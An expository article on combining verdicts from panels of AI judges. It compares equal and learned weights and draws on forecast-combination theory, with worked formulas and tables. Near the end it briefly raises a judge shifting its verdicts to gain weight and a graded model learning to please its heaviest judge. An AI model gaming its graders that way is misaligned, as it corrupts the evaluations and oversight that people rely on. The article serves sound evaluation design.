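# Equal or learned weights for panels of AI judges

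## Panels of AI judges and the ways to combine their verdicts

An AI judge is an AI model, usually a large language model, that scores, compares or approves the output or conduct of another system. An evaluator gives the judge grading instructions and the item to be judged (an essay, an answer, a log of what a software agent did), and the judge returns a verdict. AI judges came into use because human graders are slow and expensive and simpler automatic checks are crude. For example, a program that searches for the exact wording of the reference answer will mark a correct answer wrong if the date is written in a different order.

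A panel is a set of AI judges that all assess the same item. Each judge's verdict can be a vote (pass or fail), a score on a scale, a preference between two outputs, or a probability. The main choice in combining the verdicts into one is whether to weight all judges equally or give more weight to those with a better record.

Evaluators use panels mainly because any single model is biased. Language models tend to favour their own text, so *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) averaged the scores of three judges from different companies. Judges also differ in how strict they are. Some of these biases should cancel out when the panel includes models from several companies.

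Most panels score benchmarks, where a bad verdict can move a model up or down a ranking. Developers also use judges' scores as the reward in training, where the choice of judge shapes the model. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model under five different judges with the same grading rubric. Its score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. The spread between judges was about as large as the gain from training under the worst of them. A third use is oversight, in which a panel reads records of what AI agents did and picks out the ones a person should look at.

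### Rules that count every judge equally

Equal weighting means combining verdicts so that each judge counts the same. The usual rule for scores is the mean, but the median takes the middle score, and a trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores before averaging the rest. The usual rule for votes is the majority. Some evaluators require unanimity, which also treats the judges alike but gives each one a veto.

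These rules can disagree on a single item. Suppose three judges score a summary out of 10, with 7 as the pass mark. Judge A gives 9, judge B gives 8 and judge C gives 2.

| Rule | Working | Result | Pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (9 + 8 + 2) / 3 | 6.3 | No |
| Median | middle of 2, 8, 9 | 8 | Yes |
| Trimmed mean | drop 9 and 2 | 8 | Yes |
| Majority vote | pass, pass, fail | 2 of 3 | Yes |
| Unanimity | pass, pass, fail | not unanimous | No |

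With three judges, the trimmed mean equals the median, and the two can differ only with five or more. When an odd number of judges share one pass mark, the median and the majority vote always agree on whether an item passes, because the middle score clears the mark exactly when more than half of the scores do. The main difference is therefore between the mean, which lets one very low score fail an item, and the rules that limit any one judge's influence.

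The median is the better rule if C gave a 2 because it misread the summary. But if C was the only judge to notice that the summary contains an invented figure, the median discards the only correct verdict. No rule that treats the judges alike can distinguish these cases, because doing so requires knowing how reliable C has been on other items.

### Learned weights and where the trust comes from

Learned weights are estimated from data on how reliable each judge has been. In the simplest version, the combined score is a weighted mean, *w*<sub>A</sub>·9 + *w*<sub>B</sub>·8 + *w*<sub>C</sub>·2, with weights that add up to 1. Equal weighting sets each weight to 1/3. If C has been the most reliable judge and the learned weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the summary scores 4.5 and clearly fails. If A has been the most reliable and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it scores 8.0 and passes.

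The most direct evidence of reliability comes from labelled items, whose correct verdicts the evaluator already has, usually from people. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) orders five ways of combining verdicts from simplest to most complex. The simplest is the plain mean, adjusted to match the human labels. Next come a single reliability figure per judge, a regression with a separate weight for each judge, and a regression with extra terms for pairs of judges. The most complex is a table with an entry for every possible pattern of verdicts. Each step can capture more about how the judges behave but needs more labels. Seven judges voting pass or fail can produce 128 patterns, and seven scoring from 1 to 5 can produce 78,125. Zhu and colleagues use only one block of the labels to fit the combination, and reserve a second for choosing and ordering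 the judges and a third for picking the winner among the fitted candidates.

Labels are often missing, and some methods then learn from agreement among the judges. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, assumes that each item has a hidden quality and estimates that quality together with how sharply each judge's ratings rise with it. A judge whose ratings are close to random gets almost no weight. The method needs no human grader, but it assumes that the judges' ratings of an item are independent of each other given its true quality. When several judges share a mistake, the method therefore treats their agreement as a sign that they are reliable.

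How much to trust a judge can also be predicted separately for each item. Liu and colleagues take the probabilities that a judge assigns to each rating from 1 to 5 and compute a weight of 1 / (1 + variance). A judge that puts all its probability on 4 has variance 0 and weight 1. A judge split evenly between 1 and 5 has an average rating of 3, variance 4 and weight 0.2. The two judges' weighted mean is (1·4 + 0.2·3) / 1.2, or about 3.8, compared with an unweighted mean of 3.5. This method relies on the judge being less certain when it is more likely to be wrong, and doesn't use the judge's track record.

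In the training experiments, confidence weighting did not help by itself. Training with a plain mean of two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, gave a HealthBench score of 0.307, between the scores for each judge alone (0.296 and 0.338). Leaving out the roughly 5% of responses on which those two disagreed most raised it to 0.347. Confidence weights on a different pair, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, gave 0.330, slightly below DeepSeek alone. The best configuration used confidence weights and also left out the responses with the most disagreement, and it reached 0.364. However, GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, so some of that last gain may come from training the model to suit its grader. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the best ensemble scored 0.412, only slightly above the 0.406 for the best single judge.

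### Choices between equal and fully fitted weights

An evaluator who distrusts both extremes has several options in between. One is to drop the judge with the worst record and count the others equally. Another is to cap the weight that any judge can hold. A third is shrinkage, which pulls learned weights part of the way back towards equal ones:

*w* = (1 − λ) × (learned weight) + λ × (1 / number of judges)

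Here λ runs from 0, which keeps the learned weights, to 1, which makes all weights equal. In the example above, the summary scored 4.5 under the learned weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Dropping judge A gives 5.0. Capping C at 0.5 and sharing the surplus equally gives about 5.2. Shrinking halfway, with λ = 0.5, gives 5.4, compared with 6.3 for the plain mean. All three methods hedge against estimation error, the gap between a weight computed from limited data and the weight that would be best if everything were known.

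A panel can also correct a judge's scale without changing the judge's weight. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark with five judges, estimates how harshly each judge marks (a fixed effect for each judge) and accounts for this when ranking models. Such a correction matters less if every judge marks every model and each judge is equally strict with all of them. The three judges in *SecRespond* (2026), a test of how AI agents respond to security breaches, differed mostly in overall strictness, and averaging their scores did not change the ranking of the models.

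### From the 2024 proposal to current panels

The present practice goes back largely to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). At the time, most evaluators used one large model, GPT-4, as their judge. Verga and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, proposed replacing it with three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. They combined correct-or-incorrect verdicts by majority vote, but averaged scores from 1 to 5 because three judges often have no majority on a five-point scale.

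The panel's verdicts agreed with human verdicts more closely than GPT-4's did on three question-answering datasets. On Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, the panel scored 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, and GPT-4 scored 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830. The panel cost between an eighth and a seventh as much to run as GPT-4.

The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat favored the panel, since telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its score on the first dataset from 0.627 to 0.725. The panel also beat its own best member by only 0.014 on the first dataset and 0.004 on the second, and on the third Haiku alone did slightly better. The results are good evidence for using several small judges instead of one large one. But Verga and colleagues tested no learned weights, so the results offer little evidence on whether the three judges should count equally.

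Most ensembles of AI judges nevertheless count each judge equally, by averaging or majority vote, as Ahn notes. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) grades German law essays by the median of three judges' scores. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2026) gives two judges a weight of 50% each.

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-documented panel, built at Microsoft to test how well AI systems understand Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. For the harder part of the benchmark, experts broke the reference answers to 120 questions into 5,414 small claims. Three AI judges each decide whether a system's answer states a given claim, and the majority verdict stands. To see how much each judge matters, Shaik and colleagues left out one at a time. The omitted judge's vote decides the outcome only when the other two disagree.

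| Judge left out | Its own pass rate | Other two agree | Other two split | Kappa of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.5% | 86.0% | 14.0% | 0.724 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.7% | 88.9% | 11.1% | 0.773 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 53.6% | 78.0% | 22.0% | 0.579 |

The three judges have equal weights but unequal influence. Claude is lenient and Gemini is strict, so they often split, and GPT-5.4, which sits between them, decides 22% of all claims, twice Gemini's share. Shaik and colleagues conclude that all three judges should stay. The figures show that none is redundant, but not that the deciding votes are correct, because the exercise compares the judges with each other and not with people. Influence was more even in *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies wargaming practice to AI grading. Removing any one of four judges moved the median ruling by nearly the same amount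 and changed the outcome in 3.8% of cases.

Whether a panel is worth the extra work is less settled. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software specification design, compared AI verdicts with those of two human reviewers. A single AI judgment matched the reviewers on 91.3% and 88.5% of criteria, and the majority of nine judgments matched them on 92.4% and 89.7%. The eight extra judgments therefore raised agreement by about one point. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) averages two judges in its test of answers drawn from a document, but uses Gemini 2.5 Pro alone in its test of factual recall, after a mixed panel of three produced the same rankings. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests the use of software tools, likewise ranks models by one primary judge and uses two others as a check. There, however, the choice of judge affects the ranking near the top, with Claude Opus 4.7 coming second, third or fifth.

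In oversight, disagreement within the panel is often more useful than the combined verdict. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tested five judges on 243 records of agents acting in risky situations. Individual judges matched the reference label between 63.0% and 74.1% of the time. When all five agreed, which happened in 86 cases, they were right 97.7% of the time. In the 140 cases with only a majority, the best single judge was right 60.7% of the time. An evaluator can therefore accept the unanimous verdicts and send the rest to a person. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by agents, takes a similar approach with three repeated judgments per record. It flags a case for human review if the vote is split or the average confidence is below 0.8, and it uses the confidence figures only for this sorting, not as probabilities. Panels can apply a stricter rule where a wrong approval would be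 especially harmful. The juries in *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026), for example, accept a piece of AI-written database code only if every judge does.

### Why forecasters' experience bears on the question

Forecasters have faced the choice between equal and learned weights for decades. Like people who run panels of AI judges, they have many fallible sources, few known outcomes from which to estimate weights, and conditions that change before the estimates are stable. Their best-known result, the forecast combination puzzle, is that a simple average repeatedly beats combinations with fitted weights. AI judges also change quickly. The FACTS team replaced all three of its original judges within a year, and a weight learned for Gemini 1.5 Pro may be of little use for its successor.

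AI judges differ from forecasters in other ways. A forecaster may make a few predictions a year and then wait for the outcomes, whereas a new AI judge can build a record in a day by working through an entire labelled set. This should make the judges' weights easier to estimate. But judges may have learned from much the same training data and so make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones.

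Another difference is that forecasters can check an inflation forecast against the actual figure, whereas the correct grade for an essay is itself a human opinion. Zubaer and colleagues cite a regrading exercise in which the harshest and most generous marks for the same law exam answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. Weights learned from one examiner's labels would partly reflect that examiner's taste.

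## Theory: the best weights and the cost of estimating them

An evaluator who knew exactly how reliable each judge was and how often the judges made the same mistakes could calculate the best weights, which would never do worse than equal weights. In practice, the evaluator estimates reliability from a limited number of labelled items, and errors in those estimates make the combined verdict worse. Learned weights beat equal weights only when the best weights' advantage over equal weights is larger than the loss from estimation errors.

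### The best weights for scores

The economists John Bates and Clive Granger derived the standard formula in 1969 for pairs of forecasts. Newbold and Granger extended it to larger sets in 1974, according to *Forecast combinations*, a review by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022). The formula applies just as well to judges' scores.

Suppose two judges score an item whose true quality is μ, and give it *y*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub>. Neither judge is harsh or lenient on average, so each judge's errors average zero. The errors have variances σ<sub>1</sub>² and σ<sub>2</sub>² (the average squared error of each judge) and correlation ρ. If judge 1 has weight *w* and judge 2 has weight 1 − *w*, the combined score has an error variance of

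*w*²σ<sub>1</sub>² + (1 − *w*)²σ<sub>2</sub>² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσ<sub>1</sub>σ<sub>2</sub>

Plotted against *w*, this is a U-shaped curve. Its lowest point gives the best weight:

*w*\* = (σ<sub>2</sub>² − ρσ<sub>1</sub>σ<sub>2</sub>) / (σ<sub>1</sub>² + σ<sub>2</sub>² − 2ρσ<sub>1</sub>σ<sub>2</sub>)

If the judges' errors are uncorrelated, each judge's best weight is proportional to 1 divided by its error variance. For two judges with error variances of 1 and 1.5, the best weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The combined score then has an error variance of 0.600, compared with 0.625 under equal weights and 1 for the better judge alone. Most of this reduction comes from combining the judges rather than from the choice of weights.

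For a larger panel, let Σ be the table (matrix) with each judge's error variance on the diagonal and the covariances between judges everywhere else, and let **1** be a column of ones. The best weights are

*w*\* = Σ<sup>−1</sup>**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ<sup>−1</sup>**1**)

At the best weights, every judge's error has the same covariance with the panel's error. If one judge's covariance were lower than the others', moving a little weight to that judge would reduce the panel's error. In symbols, Σ*w* is a multiple of **1**, so *w* is a multiple of Σ<sup>−1</sup>**1**. Dividing Σ<sup>−1</sup>**1** by **1**<sup>T</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>**1** makes the weights add up to 1. For three uncorrelated judges with error variances of 1, 2 and 4, the best weights are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, and the panel's error variance is 0.57, compared with 0.78 for the plain mean.

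It follows from the same condition that equal weights are best exactly when every row of Σ has the same sum, as Elliott (2011) proves in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*. The judges don't have to be independent. For example, suppose a panel has four equally accurate judges, two from each of two companies, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8 within a company and 0.2 across companies. Every row has the same sum, so equal weights are best. If three of the judges come from one company and one from the other, the best weights are about 18% for each of the three and 45% for the fourth, which gives an error variance of 0.564, compared with 0.625 under equal weights. Correlation is therefore a reason for unequal weights only when some judges share more errors than others do.

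### Why a judge can deserve a negative weight

Nothing in the formula keeps the weights between 0 and 1. With two judges, the weight of the less reliable one turns negative when the correlation is higher than the smaller standard deviation divided by the larger, as Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) explain in *Too similar to combine?*

Suppose judge A's errors have a standard deviation of 1, judge B's have a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation is 0.8. The correlation exceeds the threshold of 1/2, so B's weight is negative, at −1/3, and A's is 4/3. If A gives an essay 7 and B gives it 4, the combined score is 8, which is higher than either. The two judges tend to err in the same direction, and B errs by more, so B's much lower score suggests that A's score is also too low. These weights give an error variance of 0.8, compared with 1 for A alone and 2.05 for the plain mean.

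The gain depends on knowing the correlation. If the correlation is really 0.4, the same weights give an error variance of 1.51, which is worse than using A alone. The weights are most sensitive to estimation error when two judges are highly correlated and about equally reliable. Radchenko and colleagues show that a small change in the estimates can then flip a weight from strongly positive to strongly negative.

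Forecasters usually respond by trimming, or setting negative weights to zero. This moves the weights away from their best values on average but makes them much less erratic. Zero is an arbitrary cut-off, and it was rarely the best one in simulations by Radchenko and colleagues. A slightly negative cut-off kept some of the benefit of negative weights while still limiting the damage from bad estimates.

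### The best weights for votes

Votes need a different formula. Suppose judge *i* is right with probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, the judges err independently, and half of all items deserve to pass. A pass vote from a judge with accuracy 0.9 is nine times as likely on a good item as on a bad one, so it multiplies the odds that the item is good by 0.9/0.1 = 9. A fail vote from the same judge divides the odds by 9. Because the judges are independent, their factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each judge's weight is therefore its log-odds of being right:

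*w*<sub>i</sub> = log(*p*<sub>i</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>))

The item passes if the judges who voted to pass it have more total weight than those who voted to fail it.

Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that no rule is right more often than a vote with log-odds weights. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) and *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) both use a short proof that pairs each pattern of right and wrong judges with the opposite pattern. For example, with three judges, the case where only judge A is right is paired with the case where only judge A is wrong. A weighted vote that reaches the correct verdict in one of these cases must reach the wrong verdict in the other. The best possible vote is therefore correct in the more probable case of every pair, and the log-odds weights achieve this.

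A judge with accuracy 0.5 gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the opposite side. If 80% of items should pass, the evaluator adds log(0.8/0.2) to the pass side. This has the same effect as adding a judge with accuracy 0.8 that always votes to pass.

Three panels show how much the weights can matter.

| Judges' accuracies | Log-odds weights | Majority vote | Best judge alone | Best weights |
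|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 | 2.20, 0.41, 0.41 | 79.2% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.39, 0.85, 0.85 | 82.6% | 80.0% | 82.6% |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 2.20, 0.85, 0.85, 0.41, 0.41 | 84.4% | 90.0% | 90.5% |

In the panel with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the majority is right 79.2% of the time. This total includes the cases where all three judges are right (32.4%), where the strong judge and one weak judge are right (43.2%), and where only the two weak judges are right (3.6%). But the strong judge's weight of 2.20 exceeds the other two judges' combined 0.82, so the best rule is to follow the strong judge and ignore the others.

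In the panel with accuracies 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the two weaker judges have a combined weight of 1.70, enough to outvote the best one. The log-odds rule therefore gives the same verdict as a simple majority on every item, and no weighting can do better. With three judges and positive weights, ties aside, either one judge outweighs the other two combined or the majority decides, so the exact weights matter only in determining which case applies. Two judges with accuracy 0.7 can outvote a third unless its accuracy is above about 84.5%.

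Larger panels allow rules between following the best judge alone and taking a majority vote. In the five-judge panel, the best judge decides unless all four others disagree with it. This rule is slightly better than following that judge alone and much better than a majority vote.

Real panels can fall close to the point where majority vote stops being the best rule. If three independent judges voted pass or fail with accuracies of 74.1%, 63.0% and 63.0%, the highest and lowest figures in *AURA-Eval*, majority vote would still be best. But if the most accurate judge reached 74.4%, it should outvote the other two.

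The evaluator has to estimate these accuracies, usually from each judge's share of correct verdicts on a labelled set. Suppose the set for the 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 panel has 20 items and the two weaker judges each get their expected 14 right. The strongest judge is expected to get 16 right. If it gets 17 or more, which happens about 41% of the time, its estimated weight is large enough to overrule the other two, and the panel's true accuracy falls from 82.6% to 80%. Using a majority vote when the strongest judge should overrule the others can lower accuracy more, by 10.8 percentage points in the 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 panel.

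A perfect record causes a worse problem, because a judge that gets every labelled item right receives an infinite weight. With ten labelled items, this happens to a judge with accuracy 0.8 about one time in nine. For small samples, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a milder weight, the estimated accuracy minus 1/2, which cannot exceed 0.5. However, it undervalues a highly accurate judge. Five judges with accuracy 0.6 can outvote one with accuracy 0.99 under this weight, whereas log-odds weights require twelve. Berend and Kontorovich also prove that, without some prior assumption about the accuracies, no rule for turning the judges' records into a verdict is best in every case.

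Independence is the most restrictive assumption in this theory. If a panel includes two copies of the same judge, the log-odds rule counts the same evidence twice. The Kish formula converts the correlation between judges into an effective number of votes, which measures how much information such a panel has lost.

### What estimation adds to the error

For scores, Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues work out what happens when the weight is estimated in *The forecast combination puzzle*. Two judges' combined score is *y*<sub>2</sub> + *w*(*y*<sub>1</sub> − *y*<sub>2</sub>), so any error in *w* is multiplied by the gap between their scores.

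One is bias. Even if both judges are right on average, the combined score averages

μ + cov(*w*, *y*<sub>1</sub> − *y*<sub>2</sub>)

The covariance is positive if judge 1 tends to get more weight on the items where it gives the higher score, and the combined score is then too high on average. The covariance is zero if the evaluator fits the weights on separate labelled items and leaves them fixed. It can matter for weights that depend on the item, such as the confidence weights Liu and colleagues used. If judges are more confident when they give high ratings, those weights will favour high ratings.

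The other effect is extra variance. When the weight is independent of the new scores, the error variance is

(the variance formula above, at the average weight) + var(*w*) · var(*y*<sub>1</sub> − *y*<sub>2</sub>)

The extra term comes from the estimated weight's random deviation from its average. This deviation adds to the combined score an error equal to the deviation times the gap between the judges' scores. The added error is uncorrelated with the error from using the average weight, so the two variances add. The added variance is large when the weight is uncertain or the judges often disagree. If the weight and the scores are not independent, further terms appear, which can also change the best average weight.

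Estimating the weights raises the whole U-shaped curve by var(*w*) · var(*y*<sub>1</sub> − *y*<sub>2</sub>). Equal weights involve no estimation, so they stay on the original curve. They are usually not at its lowest point, but they can still be below the lowest point of the raised curve. In that case the plain mean beats the estimated "optimal" weights, even though the true optimal weights would beat the plain mean. With enough estimation error, a combination that uses estimated weights can do worse than a single judge.

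Claeskens and colleagues checked this with a million simulated time series per setting. They combined two simple forecasts of each series' next value, using weights fitted on 30 earlier values. The table gives the error variance for three of their settings.

| Ratio of the two forecasts' error variances | Equal weights | Fitted weights, ignoring covariance | Fitted weights, using covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
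| 1.0 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| about 1.3 | 1.464 | 1.441 | 1.464 |
| about 2.3 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

The full formula increased the error variance by 3.5% when the forecasts were equally good and reduced it by about 16% when one was much better than the other. Ignoring the covariance barely increased the error variance in the first case and kept most of the reduction in the second.

### How many labels it takes to beat equal weights

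With two judges, the loss from using equal weights is (*w*\* − 1/2)² · var(*y*<sub>1</sub> − *y*<sub>2</sub>). The loss from estimating the weight also contains the factor var(*y*<sub>1</sub> − *y*<sub>2</sub>), so this factor cancels when the two are compared. Fitting the weight is therefore better than using equal weights only if the fitted weight's standard error is smaller than the distance between the best weight and 1/2.

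We can express this as a number of labels if we assume that the judges' errors are normally distributed, average zero and are uncorrelated, and that the evaluator knows this. The evaluator estimates each judge's error variance from *n* labelled items and uses the resulting weight on new items. The variance of this estimated weight is then approximately 4*w*\*²(1 − *w*\*)² / *n*.

| Error variances | Best weight for the better judge | Error variance, equal weights | Error variance, best weights | Largest standard error at which fitting pays | Labels needed to break even |
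|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1.1 | 0.524 | 0.525 | 0.524 | 0.024 | about 440 |
| 1 and 1.25 | 0.556 | 0.563 | 0.556 | 0.056 | about 80 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.600 | 0.100 | about 23 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.167 | about 7 |

The approximation is rough for very small sets. With variances of 1 and 1.5, learned weights match the plain mean at about 23 labels, and 100 labels bring the error variance down to 0.606, about three quarters of the possible gain. With variances of 1 and 1.1, they need about 440 labels to match the plain mean, and even perfect weights would reduce the error variance by only 0.2%. An evaluator who can't tell which of two judges is better therefore loses little by weighting them equally.

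More judges mean more weights to estimate. Elliott calculates that fitting weights for *m* judges on *T* labelled items increases the error variance by a fraction of about (*m* − 1)/*T* under favourable conditions. For five judges, the increase is about 4% with 100 labels and 0.4% with 1,000. Ahn's *AGORA* gives a break-even theorem for weights learned from agreement, without labels.

### How much the best weights can gain

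Estimation error can explain the success of simple averages only if the best weights would improve on them just slightly. Without restrictions, that improvement has no limit. For example, if judge B's error is always twice the size of judge A's and in the opposite direction, weights of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B cancel the errors exactly, while the plain mean is wrong by half of A's error. Elliott therefore asks how large the improvement can be in conditions typical of professional forecasters. He assumes that all forecasters are equally accurate, that no two have negatively correlated errors, and that none deserves a negative weight.

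Under these restrictions, the error variance of an equal-weight average is at most 11% above the best possible for three forecasts and at most 25% above it for four. The worst case for three is two forecasts with uncorrelated errors and a third whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with each of theirs. The third then adds nothing to the average of the other two, so its best weight is zero. But forecasters' errors are rarely uncorrelated. If the errors of the two useful forecasts have a correlation of 0.4 and the third still adds nothing, averaging all three raises the error variance by less than 5%.

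Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, examined typical cases as well as the worst ones by drawing many random correlation patterns that satisfy the same restrictions. In the vast majority of them, the plain mean was less than 5% worse than the best weights. With seven forecasts and 100 past outcomes, the expected loss from estimating the weights was larger than nearly all of the possible gains. With 200 past outcomes, it was still larger than about 90% of them.

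These bounds apply only in part to AI judges. They assume equal accuracy, whereas a panel may combine a strong judge with much weaker ones, as in the 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 example. The possible loss also grows with the number of judges. In one of Elliott's examples with ten forecasts, four have independent errors and the other six are copies of one another, and averaging gives more than twice the error variance than the best weights would. Elliott and Liao consider near-copies unlikely among forecasters, since someone would notice and drop them. They are more plausible among AI judges, given Kohli's finding that nine judges provided about as much information as two. An evaluator with several thousand labelled items can also realistically pursue gains of a few percent, unlike an economist with 100 quarterly outcomes.

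In the worst cases under these restrictions, the best weights are always zero for some forecasts and equal for the rest. Elliott therefore proposes averaging the forecasts in every possible subset and keeping the subset whose average did best on past data. He tested this on simulated sets of four forecasts with 40 past outcomes. When equal weights were truly best, the plain mean had 7% less error than fitted weights, and the best subset did about as well as fitted weights. In a case close to the worst for averaging, the plain mean had 12% more error than fitted weights, and the best subset had 4% less. For a panel of judges, the method means using labels to choose the judges and then weighting them equally.

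Errors that all judges share further reduce the gain from learned weights. *Forecast Combination when Outcomes are Difficult to Predict* (Elliott, 2011) shows that adding the same random error to every forecast leaves the best weights unchanged but makes them less useful, because no weighting can remove that error. In the paper's simulation, the best weights were 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. The plain mean had 26% more error than the fitted weights when the shared error had a standard deviation of 1, but only 2% more when the standard deviation was 3. When it was 4, the plain mean was slightly better. An evaluator can therefore find weights that are clearly unequal and still gain almost nothing by using them.

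### Matching the best judge or beating it

The panel with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 can at best match its strongest judge, while the panel with accuracies 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 can beat all of its members. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Qian, Rolling and colleagues, 2015) calls the first goal combining for adaptation and the second combining for improvement, and argues that many comparisons of weighting methods are misleading because they ignore the difference.

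Adaptation, which means finding the best of *K* candidates, adds much less estimation error than finding their best mixture. The added error is of order log(*K*)/*T* for the best candidate, where *T* is the number of past outcomes, and of order *K* log(1 + *T*/*K*)/*T* for the best mixture when *T* is larger than *K*². For five judges and 500 labelled items, these come to 0.003 and 0.046. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that the added error is many times larger for the mixture.

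Qian and colleagues simulated two situations. In the first, one forecast used the correct model and the other was nearly useless. AFTER, a method that moves weight towards the forecast with the best record, did well, while the useless forecast made the plain mean less accurate. In the second, each forecast used a different half of the relevant information. The plain mean beat AFTER, because AFTER is designed to match the better forecast and combining the two could beat it. Regression, which estimates the best mixture directly, did best when the outcome was fairly predictable and worse than the plain mean when it was not.

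They also question the common view that the plain mean is robust. Its error rose when they added either a worthless forecast or an exact copy of an existing one to the pool, while AFTER's error hardly changed. They point out that in many published comparisons, experts had already removed the poor candidates, which makes averaging look better than it would on an unscreened pool. A panel of AI judges has had no such screening if nobody has checked the judges against labels.

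The proposed solution treats the plain mean as one more candidate. The evaluator computes the plain mean, the AFTER combination and the regression combination, then runs AFTER on these three. Under some technical conditions, the result is nearly as good as the best of the three, with additional error of order log(*K*)/*T* at most. In the simulations, it followed regression when regression worked and stayed close to the plain mean when it didn't.

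### Ignoring covariances and shrinking the weights

Estimating fewer parameters is a simpler way to reduce estimation error. Bates and Granger suggested ignoring the covariances and weighting each forecast by the inverse of its past squared error. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) supports this advice with a simulation, and *Forecast Combinations* (Timmermann, 2006) notes that simple combinations that ignore correlations often beat more refined ones.

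Leaving out the covariance can make the estimated weights much more precise. For example, if two equally accurate judges have errors with a correlation of 0.8, the best weight for each is 0.5. With 100 labelled items, the full formula estimates this weight with a standard error of about 0.15, so it could easily give weights of 0.65 and 0.35. The formula without the covariance has a standard error of about 0.03. The full formula is less precise because highly correlated judges rarely differ much, which leaves little evidence about how to divide the weight between them.

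However, ignoring covariances also gives the wrong weights when the judges are unequal. For the judges with standard deviations of 1 and 2 and a correlation of 0.8, the simplified formula gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The resulting error variance is 1.31, which is lower than the plain mean's 2.05 but higher than the better judge's 1. Inverse-error weights are therefore safest when the judges are not too different in reliability or their errors are only weakly correlated.

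Shrinkage pulls the fitted weights towards equal ones. *Bias–Variance Trade-Off and Shrinkage of Weights in Forecast Combination* describes the choice between equal and fitted weights as a trade-off between two kinds of error. Equal weights have no estimation error but ignore what the data show about the judges, while fitted weights use that information but also reflect chance variation in the data. Weights between the two can have less total error than either.

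For two judges, the calculation is short. Let δ be the distance between the best weight and 1/2, and let *v* be the variance of the fitted weight. Moving a share λ of the way towards equal weights leaves an excess error proportional to λ²δ² + (1 − λ)²*v*. This is smallest when

λ = *v* / (*v* + δ²)

At the break-even point, *v* equals δ², so the evaluator should shrink the fitted weights halfway toward equal weights. With judge error variances of 1 and 1.5 and 23 labels, equal and fitted weights both give the panel an error variance of about 0.625, while weights halfway between them give about 0.613. With 100 labels, the best λ falls to about 0.19 because the fitted weights are estimated more precisely.

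In theory, the right amount of shrinkage beats both extremes whenever the best weights are unequal and the evaluator has to estimate them. But the right λ depends on δ, which the evaluator doesn't know, and estimating δ from the same small labelled set brings back some of the error that shrinkage was meant to remove. A fixed, fairly strong λ is a reasonable choice when labels are few.

According to Wang and colleagues, Zischke and co-authors (2022) dispute that errors in the weights explain the success of simple averages. They argue that, in large samples, nearly all the sampling variability in a combined forecast comes from fitting the individual forecasting models, and practically none from estimating the weights. This objection is weaker for AI judges, because a judge's parameters are normally fixed before the evaluator collects any labels, so the weights are the main thing left to estimate.

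### What the theory assumes

The calculations above assume that each judge's reliability stays constant, so that its past errors help predict its future ones. Qian and colleagues simulated a series whose behaviour changed twice. Weights from regression on the full history gave 2.6% more error than the plain mean, and AFTER gave 4.7% more. Using only the 20 most recent observations reduced AFTER's error to 4.8% below that of the plain mean, because it no longer relied on outdated records. But it raised regression's error to 64% above that of the plain mean, because 20 observations were too few to estimate so many weights. An evaluator who discards old labels to keep up with change therefore has to use a simpler weighting method.

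The theory also assumes that the labels show the true quality of each item. Random mistakes by human graders appear in every judge's measured errors, much like Elliott's shared error. The best weights stay the same, but estimating them takes more labels. Systematic mistakes do more harm. If the graders prefer long answers, a judge with the same preference will look more accurate than it is, and more labels from the same graders will only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong weights.

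A constant difference in strictness is easier to handle, because the evaluator can subtract each judge's average error before fitting the weights. This requires one more estimate per judge.

Finally, the formulas assume that the judges' errors do not depend on the weights. If a judge changes its verdicts to increase its weight, or the system under evaluation learns to produce answers that the most heavily weighted judge favours, the errors on new items will differ from those on the labelled set. The weights will then be wrong however many labels the evaluator has.

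## Past forecasts re-scored: simple averages against fitted weights

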